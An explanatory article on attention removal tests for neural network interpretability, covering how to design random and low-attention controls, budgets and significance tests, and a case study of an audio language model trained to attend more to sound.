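# Testing attention by removing inputs: top-attended, random and low-attention occlusion

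## What question does the removal test answer?

An attention removal test checks whether a neural network's output depends on the parts of the input that receive the most attention inside the network. The experimenter removes the most-attended part of each input in a set of questions and counts how many answers are still correct. In another run on the same questions, the experimenter removes a randomly chosen part of the same size. If accuracy falls further when the most-attended part is removed, the network's answers depended more on that part than on a random one. Researchers have run versions of this test on models that process text, images and sound.

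Suppose an audio language model (a system that takes in sound and text and writes text) is given a ten-second street recording and asked which animal is in it. The model answers "a dog", and its attention is highest on two seconds in the middle, where a dog barks. This suggests that the model used those two seconds, but its attention could look much the same if it had guessed, since a dog is a likely answer for a street recording, or if it had used the sound of a jingling lead near the end.

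### What an attention weight is

Most current language models are transformers, which divide their input into positions and represent each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In text, a position is a word or a piece of a word. In sound, it is a short slice of time. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), the spoken passages, cut to 90 seconds, took up a median of 1,170 positions, or about 13 per second. At that rate, the street recording takes up about 130 positions and the bark about 26.

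Each layer of the network updates these vectors by mixing information from other positions, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the calculation out. The position due for an update has a vector called a query, and every position it can draw on has a vector called a key. Multiplying query and key entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length gives a score s for each position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

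wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so one position's weight can rise only if the others' total weight falls. Removing the top position while keeping the other two scores the same raises the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

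The absolute size of an attention weight means little by itself. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, one Qwen model gave 9.2 times as much attention per position to a passage given as text as to the same passage given as audio, because the audio's share of attention was spread over many more positions. The removal test avoids this problem by using only the ranking of positions within one input.

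### Why a weight is not yet an effect

Attention multiplies each position's weight by a vector and adds up the results. Kobayashi and colleagues write this sum as w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + wₙf(xₙ), where f(x) is a position's vector after the network has transformed it with learned matrices. Suppose the three transformed vectors in the example have lengths 0.1, 1 and 1. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.07, 0.24 and 0.09, so the position with two thirds of the attention contributes least. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer for text, where separator markers, commas and full stops received large weights but added little to the result.

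A model also computes more than one set of weights. The version of BERT in that study computes 144, one for each of the 12 attention "heads" in each of its 12 layers. A model that writes its answer word by word computes new sets for every word. "Attention is highest on these two seconds" therefore summarizes many numbers, and it depends on how someone combined them. *Escape the Language Prior* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the total attention to a recording both as an average over heads and as the highest value from any single head.

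Information can also reach the answer by a path that the summary misses. Each layer builds on the one below, so in the upper layers the vector at the bark's position may hold information from elsewhere in the recording, and vectors elsewhere may hold information about the bark. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, make this point about text classifiers, where each vector that reaches the attention layer already combines information about a word and its neighbours.

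A model that reasons in writing can also describe the sound early on and then consult its own description. Xiao and colleagues measured how much this matters on 200 questions that they class as audio-essential. They let a model write a response with the recording present, then had it continue from the first quarter, third or half of that response, once with the recording and once without. Removing the recording lowered accuracy by 17.0 percentage points after a quarter of the response, 14.0 after a third and 6.0 after half. The written text had replaced much of the information the model needed from the recording, but not all of it, even after half the response. A late reasoning step could therefore attend little to the audio and still depend on its content through the earlier text.

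### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model used those two seconds" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the bark influences the answer, so that without it the model would answer differently or less confidently. We can test this by removing the bark and comparing the result with that for the unaltered recording, provided that the removal does no other damage.

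Selectivity means that the bark influences the answer more than other stretches of the same length do. A drop in accuracy after removing the bark is not enough to show this, because removing any two seconds of a recording may reduce accuracy. The test therefore also removes random stretches for comparison.

The claim of route is that the bark influences the answer *through* the attention that the experimenter measured. Removing the bark from the recording cannot settle this, because it also removes the bark from every head and layer, and from any description the model would have written. Attention might even correctly indicate which sound matters without being how that sound influences the answer. For example, a loud, distinctive sound could attract attention in one set of heads and affect the answer through another. To test the route, an experimenter has to leave the recording intact and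 prevent chosen positions from attending to the bark, which is called attention blocking.

The removal test is designed to test the claim of selectivity. It also tests the claim of effect, but it does not settle the claim of route. Selectivity is enough for many purposes. Someone who uses an attention map to find where the evidence lies needs the map to point to the right place, regardless of the mechanism behind it.

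The test also measures an effect across a collection of recordings, since accuracy is the proportion of answers that are correct. A positive result means that highly attended stretches tend to matter more than random ones for that model and those questions. It does not show that the two highly attended seconds in any particular recording mattered to the model's answer.

### The removals and what they should show

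The share of the input that the experimenter removes is the removal budget. Two seconds out of ten make a budget of 20%. Xiao and colleagues apply three rules for spending it:

- Top-attended removal takes the parts with the highest attention weights.
- Duration-matched random removal takes randomly chosen parts of the same total length.
- Low-attention removal takes the parts with the lowest weights, again up to the same budget.

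The main result is the selectivity gap, which Xiao and colleagues call Attention Causal Selectivity:

selectivity gap = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after top-attended removal

Both accuracies must be measured at the same budget. The word "causal" in the longer name applies to the removed sound but not to the attention weights, because the experimenter intervened on the sound and used the weights only to choose where to cut.

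In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80% of questions correctly on unaltered recordings. At a budget of 20%, it scores 60% after top-attended removal, 72% after random removal and 78% after low-attention removal. The selectivity gap is 12 points (72 minus 60). Top-attended removal lowers the score by 20 points, but random removal lowers it by 8, so crediting all 20 to the attention ranking would overstate its effect.

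If attention marks the evidence that the model uses, accuracy should be lowest after top-attended removal, higher after random removal and highest after low-attention removal. Suppose the bark is the only evidence and attention is highest on it. Top-attended removal then takes the whole bark, random removal takes about a fifth of it on average, and low-attention removal takes none. The budget limits how large the gap in accuracy between the rules can be. At 0% and 100%, all three rules do the same thing to the recording, so any gap has to appear at budgets in between.

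That reasoning assumes that the evidence sits in a few places and that removal only takes evidence away. Neither is guaranteed. Xiao and colleagues caution that, in their own measurements, acoustic evidence can be spread over time and the altered recordings may differ from anything in the model's training data.

The keep test reverses the procedure by retaining only the selected parts, to check whether they are enough to produce the answer. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, uses both tests and measures how far each lowers the probability that a model gives to its original answer. Suppose that probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.55 without the selected words and 0.85 with the selected words alone. The drop after removal, called comprehensiveness, is 0.35, and larger values are better. The drop in the keep test, called sufficiency, is 0.05, and smaller values are better.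 These scores can be calculated for a single input, so they come closer than accuracy to answering the question about one street recording.

The keep test and low-attention removal are the same operation with different amounts removed. Keeping the most-attended 20% of a recording means removing the least-attended 80%. The question differs because a keep test usually retains only a small part of the recording and checks whether that part is enough.

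All these measures rest on the idea of faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Attention that peaks on a bark is a highly plausible explanation of the answer "a dog" because a person would have pointed to the same two seconds, but that agreement is not evidence of what the model did.

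Serrano and Smith count an explanation as faithful if it identifies what drove the output, even when the output is wrong. The selectivity gap is of little use for testing explanations of wrong answers, because removing part of an input cannot lower accuracy on a question the model already got wrong.

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they need a proxy for it. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses the principle behind the removal test, which is that removing truly important information should hurt performance more than removing random information. This is one of several proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and how to validate them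 is still an open problem.

### Where the test comes from

The method is older than the interest in attention. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across photographs while recording the output of an image classifier. In one picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball". The experiment measured the effect of covering each region, but it did not test an existing ranking of the regions.

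Pixel flipping added a ranking to the removal test. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* gave every pixel of a handwritten digit a relevance score, then inverted pixels in order of that score. The classifier's support for the correct digit fell sharply when the highest-scoring pixels were inverted first, and some threes were classified as eights. Support declined only slowly when pixels with scores near zero were inverted first.

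Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs and compared it with removal in random order. They overwrote blocks of nine by nine pixels with random values, most relevant first, until they had replaced 100 blocks covering 15.7% of the image. With this comparison, they found that a ranking based on the classifier's gradients (its sensitivity to tiny changes in each pixel) did worse than random order on one of their three photograph collections.

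In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a model's decision. Some words had negative importance, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

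Serrano and Smith extended the removal test to attention in 2019, during a dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. They compared erasing the most-attended item in a text classifier with erasing a random one. They erased items at the attention layer and left the text unchanged. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues removed stretches of the input itself, which was a sound recording.

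## How is the comparison designed and scored?

An attention removal test has seven steps, from dividing the input into pieces to scoring the answers. Each step involves choices that can change the selectivity gap, even for the same model and questions.

### Step 1: choose the units

A unit is the smallest piece the experimenter can remove or keep, such as a slice of sound, a word or a square patch of an image. With small units, the removed parts can closely match the attended parts. Larger units keep a word or a bark whole, but removing one also removes whatever is next to the attended spot.

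In video, removing whole frames tests when the evidence occurs, and removing patches within frames tests where it is. *READ* (2026), which evaluates explanations of video models, ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, or all patches across all frames together.

Changing how much of the input is removed can reverse the conclusion. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that estimate the heart's pumping performance from ultrasound video. Altering the ventricle, a pumping chamber, in two annotated frames led to one conclusion about whether the model used it, and altering it throughout the clip led to the opposite one. Altering only two frames leaves the ventricle visible in all the others.

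The number of units should also stay the same during the test, because a budget is a fraction of that number. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes a failure in DNABERT-2, a model that reads DNA in chunks of several letters. At a budget of about 10%, replacing 50 letters of a 512-letter stretch with the placeholder N broke up the chunks and lengthened the input from an average of 111.5 positions to 186.2, or 1.67 times as long. The input to HyenaDNA, which reads single letters, stayed at 513 positions, so the same budget was not equivalent for the two models.

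### Step 2: reduce attention to one score per unit

When a model with 32 layers and 32 heads writes a 20-token answer (a token is a word or part of one), it computes 20,480 attention weights for each position in the recording. The experimenter has to combine these weights into one number for each position.

Averaging over heads and taking the maximum can produce different rankings. Suppose one head gives the bark a weight of 0.60 and another gives it 0, while both give a passing car 0.35. The car ranks first by the mean (0.35 against 0.30), and the bark ranks first by the maximum (0.60 against 0.35). Taking the maximum keeps a high weight that only one specialized head assigns, but it also means one erratic head can determine the ranking.

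*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the maximum, mean and minimum over heads on 350 reading questions with Llama 3.1-8B, a language model. Each was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. The maximum scored 0.601, the mean 0.570 and the minimum 0.443. This modestly favours the maximum for finding the answer in the text, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the answer. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) averages over all heads and layers.

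Averaging across layers has a similar problem, since a few layers with strong attention can dominate. Lan and colleagues instead multiply the scores across layers, so a position needs steady attention in every layer to rank highly. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so they first multiply each layer's score by 0.8 and add 0.2. Without that added constant, the result fell from 0.601 to 0.546.

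The experimenter must also decide which output tokens to read the attention from. Reading it when the model writes "dog" may be too late. Lan and colleagues found that in 97.68% of their cases, attention scores located the answer best before the model began to write it. Averaging over the whole response avoids that problem, but it also includes words such as "the".

An answer with several tokens also requires a choice of how to combine their attention maps. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) compares ways of doing this, though it uses token activation maps rather than attention weights. Averaging over a phrase gave the most coherent maps. Using only the first token can miss a phrase whose distinctive part comes later, and taking the maximum tends to pick up stray peaks.

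The attention should come from the model's answer to the unaltered input, because the test is meant to explain that answer. Removing inputs changes how attention is distributed over the remaining positions, so recomputing the ranking at each budget would test a different explanation each time. Xiao and colleagues aggregate the attention from generated tokens to the audio, but they do not specify which heads or layers they use for their removal test.

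### Step 3: rank the units

Before ranking positions by attention, the experimenter should exclude those that hold no part of the input. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, leave out the special classification token and the padding that fills short inputs to a standard length. If such positions ranked highly, some of the top-attended removals would take away none of the input.

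The order of the lowest-ranked inputs is often close to arbitrary. Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, point out that most values in a typical map are near zero and differ negligibly. Once the high values are gone, further removal is roughly equivalent to random removal, so they never remove anything that scores below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their "attention maps" come from a network's activations and gradients rather than from attention weights, but any ranking with many near-ties has this problem. It affects low-attention removal even when few inputs are removed, because the lowest-ranked inputs are removed first.

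### Step 4: set the budgets

*ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Lan and colleagues stop at 20%, and Xu and colleagues go from 2% to 50%. Testing several budgets is better than testing one because the gap depends heavily on how the budget compares with the amount of evidence.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Random removal at a budget r takes, on average, a fraction r of any set of positions, including the top-attended set. At 5% it hardly touches that set, but at 50% it removes half of it. In the earlier example, where the bark fills 20% of the recording, is the only evidence and receives the highest attention, the three rules remove these shares of it:

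| Budget | Top-attended removal | Random removal (average) | Low-attention removal | Top-attended minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 80 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 20 points |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The difference peaks when the budget equals the length of the evidence. It then shrinks, because top-attended removal has already removed all the evidence while random removal continues to remove more. Accuracy won't follow these shares exactly, since half a bark may be enough to recognize a dog. But a small accuracy gap at a 5% or 80% budget is weak evidence against an attention ranking, because even a perfect ranking may produce only a small gap at those budgets.

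At a budget of 50%, removing the top-attended half of a recording leaves exactly the less-attended half, so it is also a keep test of the less-attended half. Low accuracy could mean that the model needed the attended half, or that the less-attended half is a poor basis for any answer. Likewise, removing the low-attention half is a keep test of the more-attended half, so *READ* does not report that keep test separately.

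Drawing the random removal only from outside the top-attended set keeps the two from overlapping. This works when little is removed, but it compares attended inputs with unattended ones rather than with typical ones. When 50% of the recording is removed, only the less-attended half is left to draw from, so the random control becomes the same as low-attention removal.

The choice of budget can also change the conclusion of a keep test. Using GPT-2, an early language model, Basu and Chakraborty compared keeping the top-attended tokens of German texts with keeping random ones. The top-attended tokens preserved the prediction better in 47.2% of comparisons when a tenth of the text was kept, and in 66.6% when half was kept. If only one of these budgets were reported, the ranking could look worse or better than chance, depending on which it was. Fixing the budgets in advance and reporting all of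 them is safer.

### Step 5: remove the attended parts and the controls

The experimenter then cuts out, silences or replaces the chosen units, or blocks attention to them. Each method can cause its own damage, so the experimenter must use the same one for every removal rule. Even then, the random control can differ from the top-attended removal in ways unrelated to attention.

#### Equal length, different shape

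The street recording takes up about 130 positions, and the bark about 26 of them in one block. Removing the bark leaves one hole of two seconds. Choosing 26 positions independently at random leaves many small holes instead. The expected number of separate holes, for k removed positions out of n, is

k × (n − k + 1) / n = 26 × 105 / 130 = 21

The total length is the same, but the average hole lasts only about a tenth of a second, so this kind of random removal almost never takes away a whole sound. A model might still recognize every sound, and accuracy after random removal would stay high. The selectivity gap would then be positive even if the two-second block removed for attention had been chosen at random. The bias can also go the other way. If the removal method leaves a click at every edge, 21 holes produce many more clicks than one, and accuracy after random removal falls for a reason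 unrelated to the evidence removed.

A better control keeps the pattern of the top-attended removal and changes only its location. It shifts every removed position by the same random distance d, and positions that run past the end wrap round to the start. For example, if the top-attended removal takes slices 5, 6 and 9 from a ten-slice recording, a shift of three removes slices 8, 9 and 2, because position 12 wraps round to position 2. The control still removes one block of two slices and one single slice, with the same spacing if the recording is treated as a loop.

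Wrapping sometimes splits a block between the end and the start of the recording, and the experimenter can discard those shifts. Shifting also assumes that all parts of the recording are similar. If every clip opens with silence, some shifted masks will remove silence, and attention will look selective merely because it avoids the silence. In an image, the mask has to move in two directions. In text, a shifted mask keeps the length of a removed phrase but may start in the middle of another phrase.

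Xiao and colleagues describe their random regions as duration-matched, without reporting their block lengths. Basu and Chakraborty match only the number of tokens.

#### How many random draws?

A random control that shifts whole blocks needs more draws than one that removes scattered positions, because the amount of the bark it removes varies more from draw to draw. A scattered draw usually removes between three and seven of the bark's 26 positions. Of the 129 possible block shifts, 79 miss the bark completely, and some of the rest remove nearly all of it.

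The choice of random removal can change measured accuracy enough to matter. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model answers each one correctly after 72% of the possible random removals. With one draw per question, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so a three-point gap could come from the draw alone. With 50 draws per question, this falls to about 0.45 points. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a test on microscope images of rock grains, averages its random reference over three orderings for each grain. Xiao and colleagues do not report a number of draws for their test.

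#### Controls other than random removal

Beating random removal is weak evidence for an attention ranking if a simple rule would beat it too. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre of a picture may do better than chance without any information about the model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that an evaluation should compare against the best trivial control rather than a random map. For sound, such a control might remove the loudest stretches. If this lowers accuracy as much as top-attended removal does, the attention ranking has done no better than ranking by loudness.

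Another useful control is to remove evidence that a person has marked. The echocardiography study recommends this because a deletion curve depends on the ranking it is supposed to test. When top-attended removal does no more damage than random removal, the ranking may have missed the evidence, or the model may not have used the recording at all. Removing the bark that a listener marked helps distinguish these explanations. If the model still answers correctly after top-attended removal but not after the bark is removed, attention was highest in the wrong place.

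### Step 6: rerun the model

The experimenter then gives the model the altered input and either has it generate a new answer or measures the new probability of the original one. Lan and colleagues generate a new output at every budget. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead measures how much the log-probability of a known target token falls.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, this choice affects what the comparison measures. Regenerating both the reasoning and the answer tests whether the answer depends on the sound at all, either directly or through the reasoning. Reusing the original reasoning, as Xiao and colleagues did in their experiment with partial responses, tests whether the answer still depends on the sound once that reasoning has been written.

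A model's answer can change when it is generated again, even if no input is removed. In the same experiment, the model reproduced its original final answer in only 92.0% of cases when it continued from the first quarter with the recording still present. An experimenter who counts changed answers should therefore also rerun the unaltered inputs to avoid mistaking some of this variation for an effect of removal.

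### Step 7: score the results

#### Accuracy and changed answers

Accuracy is easy to interpret and is the basis of the selectivity gap. It is the better measure of whether the input helps the model, but it registers only changes between right and wrong. The proportion of changed answers also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another, so it is the better measure of whether the input influences the model. When Xiao and colleagues removed the recording after a quarter of the response, agreement with the original answer fell by 29.5 points, from 92.0% to 62.5%, while accuracy fell by 17 points.

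#### Confidence

If p(x) is the probability of the model's original answer given the full input x, and r is the selected part, the two *ERASER* scores are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Both scores can register a change even when the answer stays the same, and both also work for wrong answers. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after the removal. To get a single budget for each dataset, *ERASER* uses the average length of the passages that people marked as evidence. It also averages the scores over its five budgets, so the result depends less on any one of them.

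Suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 as the budget rises from 1% to 50%. The drops are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50. *ERASER*'s formula also includes the starting point, where the drop is zero, so it divides the total of 1.17 by six and gives 0.195. Random removal lowers confidence too, so that score means little without a comparison. *ERASER* does report its averaged scores for randomly ordered tokens, so Basu and Chakraborty are not quite right to criticize it for lacking random baselines. They more reasonably object that the benchmark does not test whether the difference from random could be due to chance.

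#### Area under the curve

Many researchers plot accuracy or confidence against the budget and report the area under the curve. If they remove the most-attended parts first, a smaller area means that removing parts in that order does more damage. Some papers report the area *over* the curve, where larger is better, and *Jacobian Scopes* reports changes in log-probability, where more negative is better. Readers have to check whether higher or lower scores are better before comparing two papers.

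An area also doesn't show where the curves separate. A ranking that places the evidence in the top 5% and one that reaches it only at 40% can have similar areas if accuracy falls further later on under the second. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each drop in accuracy by the budget at which it begins. A 10-point drop that starts at a budget of 10% counts as 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, while the same drop starting at 40% counts as 0.25. This gives more weight to early drops, but the weighting is a choice, and the score no longer has a simple unit.

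Lan and colleagues use symmetric relevance gain, which is the area for bottom-first removal minus the area for top-first removal. This measure does not replace a comparison with random removal. Suppose accuracy is 70% after top-attended removal, 70% after random removal and 78% after low-attention removal. Top and bottom differ by 8 points, but the selectivity gap is zero because top-attended removal lowers accuracy no more than random removal does. The ranking has identified material the model can do without, but not the material it needs most.

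### Could the gap be due to chance?

Both removals use the same questions, so the analysis should compare their results question by question. Suppose the earlier hypothetical scores, 60% after top-attended removal and 72% after random removal, come from 200 questions with one random draw per question. The model might answer 34 questions correctly only after random removal and 10 correctly only after top-attended removal. The other 156 would have the same result under both, so they don't show which removal does more damage.

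McNemar's test gives the probability that 44 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 10, which is about 0.0004. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 6 to 18 points. Wrongly treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would widen it to about 3 to 21. The bootstrap also gives a paired interval. The experimenter draws 200 questions from the original 200 with replacement, keeping each question's two results together, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. Xiao and colleagues used both methods in their experiment with partial responses. If several questions concern the same recording, their results are not independent, so the experimenter should draw whole recordings instead.

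Small samples often cannot show whether a ranking differs from random order, and failing to find a difference in one is not evidence that there is none. The petrographic study tested its rankings on 30 grains and reported paired differences from random order with confidence intervals. With so few grains, it could neither rank the methods nor show that any was equivalent to random order.

#### The randomisation test

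A randomisation test asks whether the attended set stands out among many random sets of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty use it for keep tests, and it works for removal in the same way:

1. Remove the top-attended set and record the damage, such as the fall in confidence.
2. Remove M random sets of the same size, one at a time, and record the damage from each.
3. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of the random sets that did less damage than the top-attended set.
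4. Calculate p = (1 + number of random sets that did at least as much damage) / (M + 1).

Suppose removing the top-attended two seconds lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.35, and 3 of 99 random removals lower it by at least as much. The win rate is 96/99, or 97%, and p is (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the attended set as one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero.

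A high win rate can come with a p above the usual threshold of 0.05. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of two words kept from a short film review, which preserve the prediction better than 46 of 50 random sets. They take this 92% win rate as a sign of strong faithfulness. But if the other four sets did at least as well, p is 5/51, or 0.098. With 50 draws, an explanation needs at least 49 wins to get p below 0.05. The review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", has only five words and therefore ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws would be the pair being tested. Ties don't count as wins, so even the best possible pair would usually fall short of 49.

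The test can also cover a whole set of questions. In each of 99 rounds, the experimenter draws one random removal for every question and calculates accuracy across the set. If top-attended removal gives 60% accuracy and two of the 99 random rounds give 60% or less, p is 3/100. This test accounts for chance in where the random removals fall, but the paired bootstrap is needed to account for chance in which questions were chosen.

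Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. Four budgets and three ways of combining heads give twelve tests, so an experimenter who reports only the largest gap will tend to overstate it. Basu and Chakraborty adjust for multiple tests when they evaluate many inputs, and the petrographic study reports wider intervals that hold jointly for its comparisons. More random sets also require more computation, since 50 sets mean about 50 times as many model runs.

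If the top-attended inputs form one block but the random sets are scattered, a small p-value may reflect that difference in shape. Using shifted masks as the random sets removes most of this problem. The street recording allows 129 shifted masks, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/130, or about 0.008.

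## What did the test show in an audio language model?

Xiao and colleagues ran the removal test on an audio language model that they had trained to attend more to sound. In all eight comparisons, accuracy was lower after removing the most-attended inputs than after removing random ones, by 0.3 to 6.8 percentage points. This is what we would expect if the model relies more on the inputs it attends to most, but the gaps are small for a test that probably used only about 120 questions. Removing the whole recording, in other tests from the same study, had much larger effects.

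### Why train a model to attend to sound?

The starting model was Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Xiao and colleagues observed that its attention to the recording starts high and falls close to zero as the reasoning gets longer. They call this late-stage modality collapse, and argue that the model then reasons from its own rough description of the sound, so any errors in that description go uncorrected.

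Other researchers had seen a similar imbalance in an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. *Pay more attention to audio* (2025) found consistently low attention to the audio and high attention to the instructions in the model's intermediate layers. The paper proposed raising the audio's attention weights while the model answers, without retraining.

Xiao and colleagues retrained the model instead, using Modality-Aware Policy Optimization, or MAPO. (Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same abbreviation in *MAPLE* for a different method, which groups training examples by the kinds of input they require.) MAPO builds on GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The answer's correctness has half the weight in the score, and the response's format and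 the consistency of its reasoning share the rest.

GRPO gives every word of a response equal weight in training. MAPO gives more weight to words that seem to depend on the sound. To find them, it compares the model's uncertainty about the next word with that of a copy that receives the same text but no recording. Suppose the copy splits its probability equally among four animals, while the model with the recording gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Their uncertainties, measured as entropy, are 1.39 and 0.25. The difference is large, about 1.1, so "dog" gets more weight. For a word such as "the", both models predict the word with near certainty, so the difference is close to zero.

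### The attention loss

The second part of MAPO penalizes the model for attending too little to the recording. For each word the model writes, the calculation adds up the attention each head gives to the audio, takes the highest total in each of five layers near the output, and averages the five. If this average is a, the penalty is −log(a), with a small adjustment to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Ignoring that adjustment, an average of 0.025 gives a penalty of 3.69, and an average of 0.36 gives a penalty of 1.02.

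The penalty applies only to content words, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. It grows towards the end of the response and counts ten times as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right. It falls most heavily on words for which the recording made little difference to the model's uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues treat these as places where the model attends too little to the recording. But the model may be able to predict some of them well from the text alone, and there the penalty would add attention that the model doesn't need.

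The loss rewards the total attention to the recording, regardless of which seconds receive it, so it may strengthen peaks that are in the wrong place. Xiao and colleagues derive that when the score of a single audio position changes, the audio total in one head responds at a rate of w(1 − m), where w is the position's weight and m is the head's total attention to audio. If m is 0.10, the response is 0.045 for a position with a weight of 0.05 and 0.00045 for one with a weight of 0.0005, a hundred times less. Positions share the same learned matrices, so the real changes won't follow these numbers exactly. Still, the loss by itself favours the positions the model already attends to, and any pressure to attend to the right place has to come from the rest of the training.

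### What the training changed

The attention loss raised the model's attention to the audio. Without the loss, average attention to the audio stayed near 0.025 over 800 training steps. It rose to about 0.132 with the loss at a weight of 0.05 and to 0.360 at a weight of 0.1, but a weight of 0.5 brought no further increase (0.329). Accuracy on the training questions fell as the weight increased, from 0.790 without the loss to 0.778, 0.768 and 0.742 at the three weights.

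The attention loss improved scores on new questions. Xiao and colleagues used four audio benchmarks and trained each version three times from different random seeds. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the average score was 69.48% for GRPO, 70.46% for MAPO without the attention loss and 71.39% for MAPO with it. When they trained the whole model, MAPO scored 73.25% and GRPO 70.95%. The method made little difference to a related model tuned to give short answers, whose score on one benchmark fell from 76.5% to 75.9%.

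The study also examines individual responses. Asked about a recording of a horse-drawn wagon, both the original model and MAPO without the attention loss described the sound as a metallic clatter and answered "train". The version with the loss answered correctly. In another example, about the emotions of two speakers, the loss kept attention to the audio higher, along with the difference in uncertainty between the model and its text-only copy. Xiao and colleagues point out that the loss does not directly optimize this difference, so its rise suggests that the extra attention changed the model's predictions. The argument is reasonable but rests on a few examples.

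None of this shows that the attended parts of a recording matter more than the others. The benchmark gain could come from the model using sound better in general, and attention rose because the training was designed to raise it. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran the removal test to check whether attention was connected to the model's answers.

### The removal test

They compared MAPO with and without the attention loss, at budgets of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%. For each question, they combined the attention from the generated words to the audio, then made three altered recordings by removing top-attended audio, low-attention audio, or random audio of matched duration. Their score, Attention Causal Selectivity, is the selectivity gap defined earlier. It was positive in all eight combinations of variant and budget, ranging from 0.003 to 0.068.

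The results for low-attention removal are less tidy. The order of accuracy was the same in both variants, but it changed with the budget:

| Budget | Accuracy after top-attended removal | Accuracy after low-attention removal | Expected order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below random | below random | no |
| 10% | below random | below random | no |
| 30% | below random | above random | yes |
| 50% | below random | above random | yes |

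Removing the least-attended 5% of the sound did more harm than removing a random 5%. It should have done less if attention ranked the sound by its usefulness to the model. Near-ties at the bottom of the ranking can't fully explain this, because an arbitrary choice among low-ranked parts should do only about as much harm as a random choice. The low-attention parts might carry useful information, the cuts might fall in places where they do more incidental damage, or the reversal might be chance. For these two budgets, a positive selectivity gap therefore does not mean that the ranking worked as intended at both ends.

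The results are clearer at 50% removal. With the attention loss, accuracy was 0.707 after top-attended removal and 0.846 after low-attention removal. The model was therefore about 14 points more accurate with only the more-attended half of the recording than with only the less-attended half.

At least half of the 14-point difference arises because the model can do without the sound it attends to least, and the rest because it needs the sound it attends to most. No selectivity gap in the study exceeds 0.068, so accuracy after random removal at this budget was at most 0.775, and low-attention removal beat random removal by at least 7 points. Either the less-attended half was also quite useful, or the questions were often answerable without it.

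### What the study leaves out

Xiao and colleagues do not report several details that a reader would need to interpret these numbers:

- the number of questions, the benchmark they came from and the saved version of each model
- accuracy on the intact recordings
- the number of random removals per question
- whether they cut the selected sound out, silenced it or replaced it
- confidence intervals for the gaps

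Their paper links to a code repository, which may settle some of these points.

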